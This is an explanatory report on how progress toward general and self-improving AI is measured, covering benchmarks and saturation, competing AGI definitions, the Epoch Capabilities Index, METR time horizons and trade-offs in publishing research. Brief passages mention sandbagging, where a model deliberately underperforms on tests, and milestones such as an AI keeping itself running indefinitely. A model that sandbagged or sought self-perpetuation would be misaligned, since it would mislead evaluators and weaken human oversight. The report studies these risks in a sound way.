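# Indicators of progress toward general AI and self-improving AI, and limits on research openness

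## What an indicator is, and why publication is part of the question

An indicator of AI progress is a measurable quantity or event that people take as evidence of how close AI is to a stated capability. Examples include a test score or the number of programmers a company hires. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed indicators mainly for four capabilities: matching humans across most cognitive work, working for long stretches without direction, setting up working copies of itself on other computers, and speeding up AI development, which might lead to a loop in which each improved AI helps build the next (recursive self-improvement). Any of these could quickly change how much AI does in the world and how well people can control it, so many people want early warning of them.

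Much of the evidence comes from the companies that build AI systems, and publishing some of it would help a competitor build a stronger one. Anyone choosing an indicator therefore also has to consider whether its results should be published.

### The basic terms

A threshold is a value of an indicator, fixed in advance, that should trigger some action. For example, a company might decide to guard its system's files more strictly once the system completes half of a set of week-long research tasks. Such promises are called if-then commitments.

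Some indicators move before the effects that people care about, and others move after. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop about the automation of AI research, classes tests of what AI can do as leading indicators because "capabilities precede adoption". For example, a system has to be able to repair software before a company can give it that job. Lagging indicators record effects that have already happened, such as a company laying off junior research engineers while it continues to hire research scientists. Those layoffs could come long after the engineers had lost their part in the work. Lagging indicators do have the large advantage of reflecting real use, whereas tests are run under artificial conditions.

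The usual leading indicator is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a widely used one, which consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source programming projects. An AI system has to write a working fix for each problem, and its score is the share it solves.

Benchmarks mostly measure capability, meaning what a system can do when asked, rather than propensity, meaning what it tends to do unprompted. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes an AI system with high communication skills and a low tendency to manipulate, which makes it less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. Someone who looked only at its results would underrate its skill. More capability never hurts on a task, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore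 use a scale from −3 to +3 for each of 28 propensities, including risk aversion, and mark the range within which a system should choose well on each test item. A system that can copy itself when an experimenter asks may never do so unprompted, so an experiment that tests this ability does not show whether the system has a propensity to copy itself.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI systems. Training a large model can occupy many thousands of specialised chips for months. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without its developer's help. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Capability research is research that mainly makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to build. A clear example is developing a training procedure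 that reaches the same benchmark score with half the compute.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that matches humans across most cognitive work, though proposals differ on the exact test. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at "all or almost all" cognitive tasks. It contrasts general-purpose AI with narrow AI, which does one task or a few similar ones, such as playing chess.

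### Four demands on an indicator

A good indicator measures what it is supposed to measure, changes before the event it is meant to warn of, is hard to game, and stays informative as scores rise, but few indicators meet all four criteria.

Psychologists call the first of these properties construct validity, and they have long worried about it because nobody can observe intelligence or personality directly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models, the kind of AI that works with text. Almost all had a weakness somewhere in the chain from concept to task to score to claim. Among the benchmarks that defined what they were measuring, nearly half used a contested definition, and only 16% of all the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Some of the flaws are easy to miss. For example, a mathematics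 exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score on a benchmark that reuses its questions will not predict how the model handles awkward numbers. The review only covers papers up to 2024, so practice may have improved. Still, a score is primarily evidence about the tasks in the test, and a claim about "reasoning" or "general intelligence" needs further argument.

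Lead time is harder to judge, because nobody knows the date of the event. The lead time can also be too short. Toner and colleagues expect that evidence of progress on the hardest parts of AI research, such as setting its direction, may appear only shortly before AI systems can do all of it. Lead time also trades off against validity, because the indicators closest to the real event, such as jobs lost or research done, tend to arrive last.

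Gaming can happen without bad faith. The most common form is contamination, where benchmark questions get into a model's training data, so the score partly reflects memory. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and the industry adopted it as a standard measure of programming ability. About eighteen months later, in February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated and recommended a successor. Scores can also be too low, because a model may perform below its real ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. This matters more when a high score has greater consequences, so it matters a great deal when scores are tied to thresholds.

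The last demand concerns saturation, the point at which systems score so high on a test that it no longer tells them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this into a number. Take the best score on a benchmark, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and divide the gap between them by its standard error, the size of gap that chance alone would often produce:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, where SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m ]

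Here m is the effective number of questions, defined as the square root of the actual number. The saturation index is exp(−R²), which is near 1 when the top models are indistinguishable and near 0 when they are far apart. On a test with 400 questions, m is 20. If the top model scores 92% and the fifth scores 90%, the index is about 0.95. If they score 90% and 60%, it is about 0.004.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks Akhtar and colleagues studied showed high saturation, an index of 0.7 or more. The exact count deserves some caution because it depends on the choice to take the square root, which was made to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating. With all 400 questions counted, the first example would drop from 0.95 to about 0.38. When Akhtar and colleagues made that change for every benchmark, the ranking barely moved, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category.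 The index also cannot distinguish a test that every leading model has mastered from one on which they are all stuck, since it measures only the gap between them.

Two of their findings bear on how to build a lasting indicator. Keeping the test questions secret made no detectable difference to saturation, but this is weak evidence because the sample included only four private benchmarks. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because the formula depends on the standard error, which shrinks as questions are added. Using more questions is still good advice, since a smaller standard error lets a test resolve smaller differences. If a test was valid and models have reached its ceiling, they can do the task, and the test is no longer useful for tracking further progress.

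### The predictions of 1957

People named milestones for AI long before there were benchmarks. On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave a banquet address to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had written it with Allen Newell, and it was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). The two men, both founders of the field, made four predictions for the next ten years. A digital computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer would write music that critics found to have real aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

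The extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) show why Simon and Newell were so confident. With their colleague J. C. Shaw, they had already written a program that found proofs of theorems. Other people's programs played decent checkers, and a computer at the University of Illinois was composing counterpoint. Simon and Newell believed they had the beginnings of a theory of heuristic problem solving, which explains how people use rules of thumb where no exact procedure exists. They expected chess to be one product of a general advance, in which machines would handle a growing range of problems until they matched the range of the human mind.

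The chess prediction came true after forty years, in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match, but not in the way the forecasters had in mind. Newell, Shaw and Simon's own chess program set out to imitate human masters, and it needed more than an hour for each move, according to a history of early chess programs in the magazine Dr. Dobb's. Deep Blue relied on special-purpose chips that searched some 200 million positions a second and on a scoring formula that its engineers had tuned for chess, neither of which could prove a theorem or draft a letter.

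As an indicator of general ability, the championship had poor validity. Deep Blue won without the planning and concentration that strong human players tend to have and can use elsewhere, though it was natural to suppose that a machine would need them too. The win did come before general AI, but by such a wide and unknown margin that nobody could have used it as a warning; in 2020 Conversable Economist still saw a considerable distance to go. The championship was also easy to game without cheating. IBM wanted to win at chess and put its effort into chess, which was enough to break the link between the result and what people had taken it to stand for. And because the event was a single yes or no, it gave no information in the forty years before the win and none afterwards. Chess ratings would have been a better gauge, since they tracked the programs' slow improvement over those years.

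Simon did not think he had been wrong. When the computer scientist William Rapaport asked him for a citation, Simon replied that the predictions were "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, 1998). He was arguably right about the direction, but it is hard to agree with him on timing, and the prediction about psychology is too vague to settle.

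Experts have since made the opposite mistake. Transpolitica's *Measuring AGI* cites a May 2014 *Wired* article on when a computer would beat the best humans at the board game Go. AI researchers tended to think it would take about ten years, professional players about twenty, and some people thought it would never happen. Less than two years later, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one. AlphaGo, too, could play only Go. A milestone that a purpose-built machine can reach is weak evidence about general ability, whether it is reached earlier or later than expected.

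### Why publication belongs to the same subject

Anyone could check in a newspaper whether a computer had beaten the chess champion. The evidence that matters now is often inside companies, which use their newest models in their own research before releasing them. Toner and colleagues found that outsiders depend almost entirely on the patchy information that companies choose to release. They think it possible that AI research could speed up enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems went into use. Governments cannot act on a threshold if they do not know that a company has crossed it, and independent researchers cannot check a claim without the data behind it.

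Yet the same findings can help other people build more capable systems. A paper on a training method that halves the cost of a model is useful evidence about the pace of progress, but it also gives competitors the method. Even a result published without the method can help, because rivals learn from it which line of work succeeds, and a new benchmark gives developers a target. Companies have commercial reasons to withhold such work, and some researchers argue for withholding it for safety reasons. The dispute is easier to follow if "openness" is split into parts, because a developer can open or close at least five things separately.

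| What is open | What other people can do with it | What they still need |
|---|---|---|
| Methods, such as a paper describing a training procedure | Reproduce the advance in a system of their own | Code, data, compute and skill |
| Code, such as the program that carries out the training | Run or adapt the procedure without working out the details again | Data and compute |
| Weights, as a file to download | Run the finished model on their own machines and train it further | Enough compute to run it |
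| Access to a model, through a chat page or a connection for other software | Use the model, and test it from outside | The developer's continued permission |
| Test results, such as a benchmark score | Judge how capable the model is | Some means of checking the result |

These come in many combinations. A developer can release weights but keep the training code and data private, so only some open-weight models count as open source, and people disagree about how much a developer must release to qualify. A developer that offers access can refuse a customer or withdraw the service, but it cannot recall weights once other people have copied them. Openness can also be limited to a chosen audience. Toner and colleagues list several options for sharing evidence on AI research automation, including a two-tier arrangement in which the government privately receives detailed figures and the public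 receives a more general report.

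## Measuring how general an AI system is

Chess and Go were poor measures of general ability because engineers could build a system that played one game and could do nothing else. Since 2023, researchers have tried to measure breadth by testing a single system on many kinds of task. Their proposals differ in which tasks they include, which people they compare the AI system with, and how they combine the results.

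OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a hard case for all of them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and has helped to solve problems that mathematicians had long been unable to solve. It also scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules players must work out. Its results on ordinary work are much weaker. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* benchmark gives AI systems 50 professional tax assignments along with the clients' files, and an attempt passes only if it earns at least 95% of the marks. GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8% of its attempts, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8%.

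Surge AI sells training data to AI developers, so it gains from showing that models still have a lot to learn, and its pass mark is harsh. But the research group Epoch AI found a similar but smaller gap when it tested models on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes giving models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grading the results by the standards applied to people. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led with an average of 65%. By comparison, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests everyday computer use.

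### Levels of performance and breadth

In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compared nine existing definitions of AGI and concluded that a useful one should cover both how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do. They combined these two dimensions in a grid, which later work at their employer, Google DeepMind, builds on.

The rows of the grid are levels of performance. An "emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The columns separate narrow systems from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Deep Blue and AlphaGo are exceptional but narrow. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues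 rated ChatGPT and its rivals as general but only emerging, because they were competent at short essays and simple programming but weaker at most other tasks.

"Skilled adults" here means adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This is a higher bar than the average adult. It also fits how employers behave, since companies fill most jobs with people who specialise in them, as Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?*

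A system's overall rating is the level it reaches on most tasks, so the rating depends heavily on how the tasks are listed. Suppose the list has 100 tasks and a system matches the median skilled adult on 55 of them. It counts as competent, and its 45 failures do not lower its rating. If someone then splits each of 20 failed tasks into two narrower ones, the list grows to 120 tasks, the system succeeds on 46% of them, and its rating drops to emerging, although the system has not changed. Morris and colleagues acknowledged that their ratings were approximate and that firm ones would require a standard set of tasks, which they did not supply.

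GPT-6 Astra therefore has no clear place on the grid. It is near the top in mathematics and well below the median tax accountant in tax, and its rating depends on how it performs on all the tasks in between. Todd reports that even a 2025 update of the paper rated the best systems of the time as "emerging". The newer models may have moved up a row, but people would have to agree on the tasks to settle this.

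### A score built from human intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range and the quality of its thinking. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' leading model of human mental abilities. Psychologists developed the model over a century by giving people many different tests and identifying groups of tests on which the same people did well. Most major intelligence tests now follow it.

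The score has ten components worth 10 points each, and 100 points means AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues published results for two models.

| Ability (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
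| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise a draft the user shared yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Think of many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
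| Speed | Multiply three small numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

More than half of the 30-point rise came from reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning. The score for memory storage, the ability to keep new information from one session to the next, stayed at zero.

A total can hide a gap like that. Consider a system with full marks on nine abilities and none for memory storage:

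9 × 10 + 0 = 90

A second system that earns nine points on every ability also gets 10 × 9 = 90, but it has no serious weakness, whereas the first would forget each client overnight. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the first case as a form of amnesia and recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights turn intelligence into a flat checklist, and notes that many real models share the first system's weakness. GPT-5, for example, could have gained another 33 points without acquiring any long-term memory.

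Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would reveal the gap, but it would also give GPT-5 a total of zero, the same as a pocket calculator. No single number works well for both revealing such gaps and distinguishing between systems that have them, which is a good reason to prefer the profile.

There is also some dispute about how much the zero matters. Users can make up for missing memory by pasting earlier material into the model's context window, the text it can take in at once, and a search tool can make up for unreliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they break down on tasks that build up days or weeks of context. A user with a shorter task may not care whether the system relies on them.

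The score's mathematics tests go up to calculus, and GPT-5 already had all ten mathematics points in 2025, so a system that proves a famous theorem gets no extra credit. This is deliberate, because the standard is one educated adult, not the best of humanity. Failures at tax work would lower the score only if they came from a weakness in one of the ten abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out specialised know-how and do not offer the score as a predictor of automation. They also specify tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, which gives developers less of a target to train on but means two graders can reach different scores. As of August 2026, the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

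Tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in machines. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the shared factor general intelligence, or *g*. A few hours of testing can therefore support conclusions about abilities that nobody tested. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without referring to this research. If a person got full marks in calculus but remembered nothing of yesterday, we would suspect a brain injury. That combination is normal for an AI system, so a good score on one test is much weaker evidence about its other abilities.

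*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, treats this as an open question that decades of testing people cannot answer. It also finds that the definition leaves unclear whether performing well when prompted is enough. A system could presumably score 100 and still need a person to set each task, so researchers separately measure its time horizon, the length of the tasks it can finish unaided.

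### A profile measured against a sample of people

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, Google DeepMind, March 2026) drops the total. Its framework has ten abilities. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of these.

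The protocol has three stages. First, evaluators give the system a broad set of tasks, each testing a particular ability. The tasks should be private so that developers cannot train on them, and an outside party should check the tasks and results. Evaluators then give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions, including the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school degree in the United States). Finally, evaluators calculate the percentage of the sample that the system beats on each ability. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten abilities would match almost anyone in the sample.

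This approach keeps the ten results separate, so a high score in mathematics cannot offset a zero in memory. A system that scores below the median on even one ability has a significant weakness under this approach. The score for a single ability can still hide gaps, however. Burnell and colleagues leave open how to combine the tasks within an ability such as problem solving, where a simple average would let excellent proofs offset poor handling of everyday problems.

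The choice of sample also matters a lot for the hard case. Most adults with a high-school education would fail a professional tax assignment, so GPT-6 Astra might beat nearly all of them at it while falling far short of an accountant. The same tax return could count as a success against this sample and as a failure under Morris and colleagues' rules. But a high-school graduate can train as an accountant, so the comparison that matters may be how well each can learn. Burnell and colleagues list learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition among the abilities with large gaps in the available tests.

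They also disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about workarounds. They think evaluators should test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people will use and because outsiders often cannot separate the parts. But if the system can go online, a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of web searching. Giving the human sample the same tools keeps the comparison fair, but the test still measures web searching instead of historical knowledge.

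So far the framework is a plan, and the paper's example profiles describe hypothetical systems. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, the announcement that accompanied the paper, Google opened a $200,000 competition for new tests of the four abilities above and of executive functions. Entries closed on 16 April 2026, and Google promised results for 1 June, but no profile of a real system seems to have appeared since. It is also still a hypothesis that a weakness in one of the ten abilities leads to failures at real work. Burnell and colleagues say that showing this will take further research, and that nobody should rely on ability tests alone when deciding whether to deploy a system.

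### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is based on the most data. It combines scores from 41 existing benchmarks into one number, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the method, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), but Epoch AI runs the index independently.

Simply averaging the scores would not work, because few models have taken all the tests and 60% on a hard test means more than 60% on an easy one. Schools have the same problem when pupils sit different exams, and the index borrows their solution, item response theory. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

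score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. Capability and difficulty share one scale. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%, and it climbs towards 100% as capability pulls ahead. The slope sets how quickly that happens. Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%.

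Nobody knows any of the three quantities in advance, so Epoch AI estimates them all together from the observed scores. Models that have taken more than one test make it possible to compare the tests' difficulties. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 0.1. An old model scores 50% on the easier test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. A newer model scores 73% on the same test, so its capability is 10 points higher. The newer model scores only 27% on the harder test, so that test's difficulty is 10 points above the newer model's capability. A third model that scores 50% on the harder test is therefore 20 points above the old model, even though those two models have no test in common.

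The ECI scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. It acknowledges that an ECI value on its own is abstract and provides a chart that converts it into expected benchmark scores. By the formula, a model whose ECI rose from 150 to 164 would improve from 59% to 82% on WeirdML and from 72% to 98% on ARC-AGI.

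The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, according to Epoch AI data from 1 September 2026. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. The best non-reasoning models had been improving by 6 points a year. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026.

Extending the line to 12 November 2026 gives 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Epoch AI reported in The Epoch Brief of 11 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174. The previous record was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. The new score is about five months ahead of the trend and near the upper edge of the interval. If the old trend still held, a score that high would occur only about one time in twenty, so it is some evidence that progress has sped up.

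The index partly solves saturation because Epoch AI can add harder tests as models master the old ones, but those harder tests have to be available. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end give little information about how capable the model is. GPT-6 Astra's results on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 are well outside that range.

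Epoch AI's index gives each system a single overall score, which hides differences between domains. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* separates the score by domain. When Epoch AI first rated GPT-6 Astra, it scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics, and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher in software engineering, at 167. Failures at ordinary work affect the overall score only if one of the index's 41 benchmarks happens to test for them.

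Adding more benchmarks based on jobs would help somewhat. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three of them in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and expect progress on them to go along with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, unlike most jobs, so a high score would not show that AI could do a whole job. In November 2026, Epoch AI again tested AI on its own staff's work, using six models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the models, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

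The index also includes no human scores, so no value on it corresponds to human-level ability, and it cannot show how far away general AI is. It works well for comparing models and noticing changes in the pace of progress, and Anthropic tracks its own models on an internal version.

### Whether "general AI" is a usable concept

Some people think it is misguided to measure how general an AI system is because the term "general AI" is too vague. People can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether general AI exists, because they define it differently. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in autumn 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI had arrived, according to the newsletter Latent Space. Two months later, Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged a stronger model to be "almost" AGI. He defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual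 tasks that people can do on a computer, a definition that leaves out most actual jobs. OpenAI's charter has a stricter definition, which is highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI and Microsoft have also reportedly considered a definition based on $100 billion in profit, which Hendrycks and colleagues reject because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions.

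The alternative is to drop the term "AGI" and watch for concrete milestones. Hendrycks and colleagues list several that could come before or after AGI, including an AI that can engineer and produce a pandemic pathogen, one that can acquire resources and keep itself running indefinitely, and one that can carry out all of AI research and development without people. Each would matter in itself. A health ministry worried about pathogens learns little from hearing that a system has reached 80% of AGI. AI research relies heavily on mathematics and programming, so a system might automate it while still getting tax returns wrong, and anyone waiting for general AI would notice this too late.

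But milestones have their own problems. Morris and colleagues discuss five tasks proposed by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, including understanding a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. A system that fails some of them may well not be general, but passing all five would not show that it is, just as winning at chess does not. Nobody would get a warning before a system passed them, either. A list of milestones also covers only the dangers its writers thought of.

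Defenders of general measurement reply that they don't need to say where general AI begins. A doctor can track a patient's strength, stamina and balance without defining "fully fit". Morris and colleagues made a similar point in 2023 when they called for definitions that describe the path to AGI instead of a single endpoint, using the standard levels of driving automation as their model. Burnell and colleagues' profile goes further by keeping the abilities separate, so people can see the order in which a system acquires them. That order can matter for safety. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that becomes strong in chemical engineering before ethical reasoning.

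This reply answers the objection that AGI has no agreed finishing line. It answers the objection of vagueness less well, because someone still has to choose the abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of their score, but Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their ten abilities and would measure it separately. Burnell and colleagues also count social cognition as its own ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skills across several others. These disagreements are at least about particular tests, and evidence about real work could help settle them.

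A profile is more useful than a milestone for seeing where AI is improving and which abilities are holding it back. It is less useful for committing in advance to some action, because a company or government would have to pick a percentile on each of ten abilities and explain why that combination is dangerous. A milestone, such as the ability to run AI research without people, gives a clearer threshold for such commitments.

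## Measuring how long an AI system can work on its own

People call an AI system autonomous either because it can finish a long piece of work without help, which is a capability, or because it does things nobody asked for, which is a propensity. Researchers measure the capability with timed tasks. Evidence about the propensity comes largely from incidents, which are much harder to quantify.

### How the time horizon works

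The best-known measure of this capability is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The difficulty of a task is measured by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, and an AI system's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which has four steps.

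The researchers first collected 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the right kind of file from a list of four. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes, and greatly speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes 8 hours.

Next the researchers timed people who had, on average, about five years of relevant experience. These testers made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

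Then they gave the same tasks to AI agents. An agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line, that let it work through many steps without a person's help. Each agent attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a pass or a fail.

Finally, they fitted a logistic curve to each agent's success rate against the logarithm of human time:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

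Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The other two quantities, h and β, describe the agent, and the fit chooses the values that best match its results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls away as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any other success rate:

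horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% success rate, the bracketed term is 1/4. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1. Its 80% horizon is 15 minutes, and it should complete a four-hour task 20% of the time. If the slope were 0.6 instead, its 80% horizon would be only 6 minutes, but it would complete the four-hour task 30% of the time. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in how dependable they are.

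The time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is easily confused with how long an agent runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in well under an hour. A long run can even be a bad sign, as when repeated failures stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty, an example given in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. It is interested in work where each step depends on earlier ones, such as debugging a complicated system.

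### From seconds to 27 hours

GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models in March 2025, had a time horizon of about an hour. Kwa and colleagues calculated that the horizon doubled about every seven months over that period (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days).

As models improved, METR needed more long tasks. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Some estimates changed substantially even though the models were the same.

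| Model | Horizon on the original tasks, in minutes (95% interval) | Horizon on the revised tasks, in minutes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The revised set also soon became inadequate. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and by May METR was warning that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

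On 20 November 2026, METR published results on a new task set with much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

The horizon grew from one hour to 27 between March 2025 and November 2026. That is log₂ 27, or about 4.75, doublings in 20 months, an average of one every 4.2 months. It would have reached only about 7 hours at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, and 47 hours at one every 3.6 months. The pace may have picked up during the period, or the new tasks may be harder for their length than the old ones, in which case the starting and ending figures are not strictly comparable.

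In 2025 Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and forecast that the time horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the horizon starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 to 4.2 months, it would reach that length in the autumn of 2027.

### How precise the numbers are

The trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon. Long tasks are the main problem, because there are few of them and people have seldom timed them. The revised task set of January 2026 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had human times for only five. Having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than all the human attempts in the original study combined.

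The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives this interval in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and did not take the 12-hour figure literally. In a technical analysis, METR (2026) recalculated the estimate without the publicly available tasks and got just over 7 hours. Most of the drop came from a handful of machine learning tasks on which the model had done very well. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks.

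In the same analysis, METR recalculated the model's horizon as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the model's record was better. A few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve extends further to the right, which gives a longer horizon. The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The tasks rated longest are probably rated that way partly because someone overestimated them, which inflates the horizons of the best models.

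Many of these errors affect all models alike, so they shift the whole line up or down without changing its slope much. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), carried the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would multiply or divide the time horizons by 2.3, turning 27 hours into 62 or 12. The doubling time itself could be off if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which can't be tested without more data from METR.

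The choice of tasks also affects the measured growth rate. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on METR's original tasks and 131 days on the revised ones.

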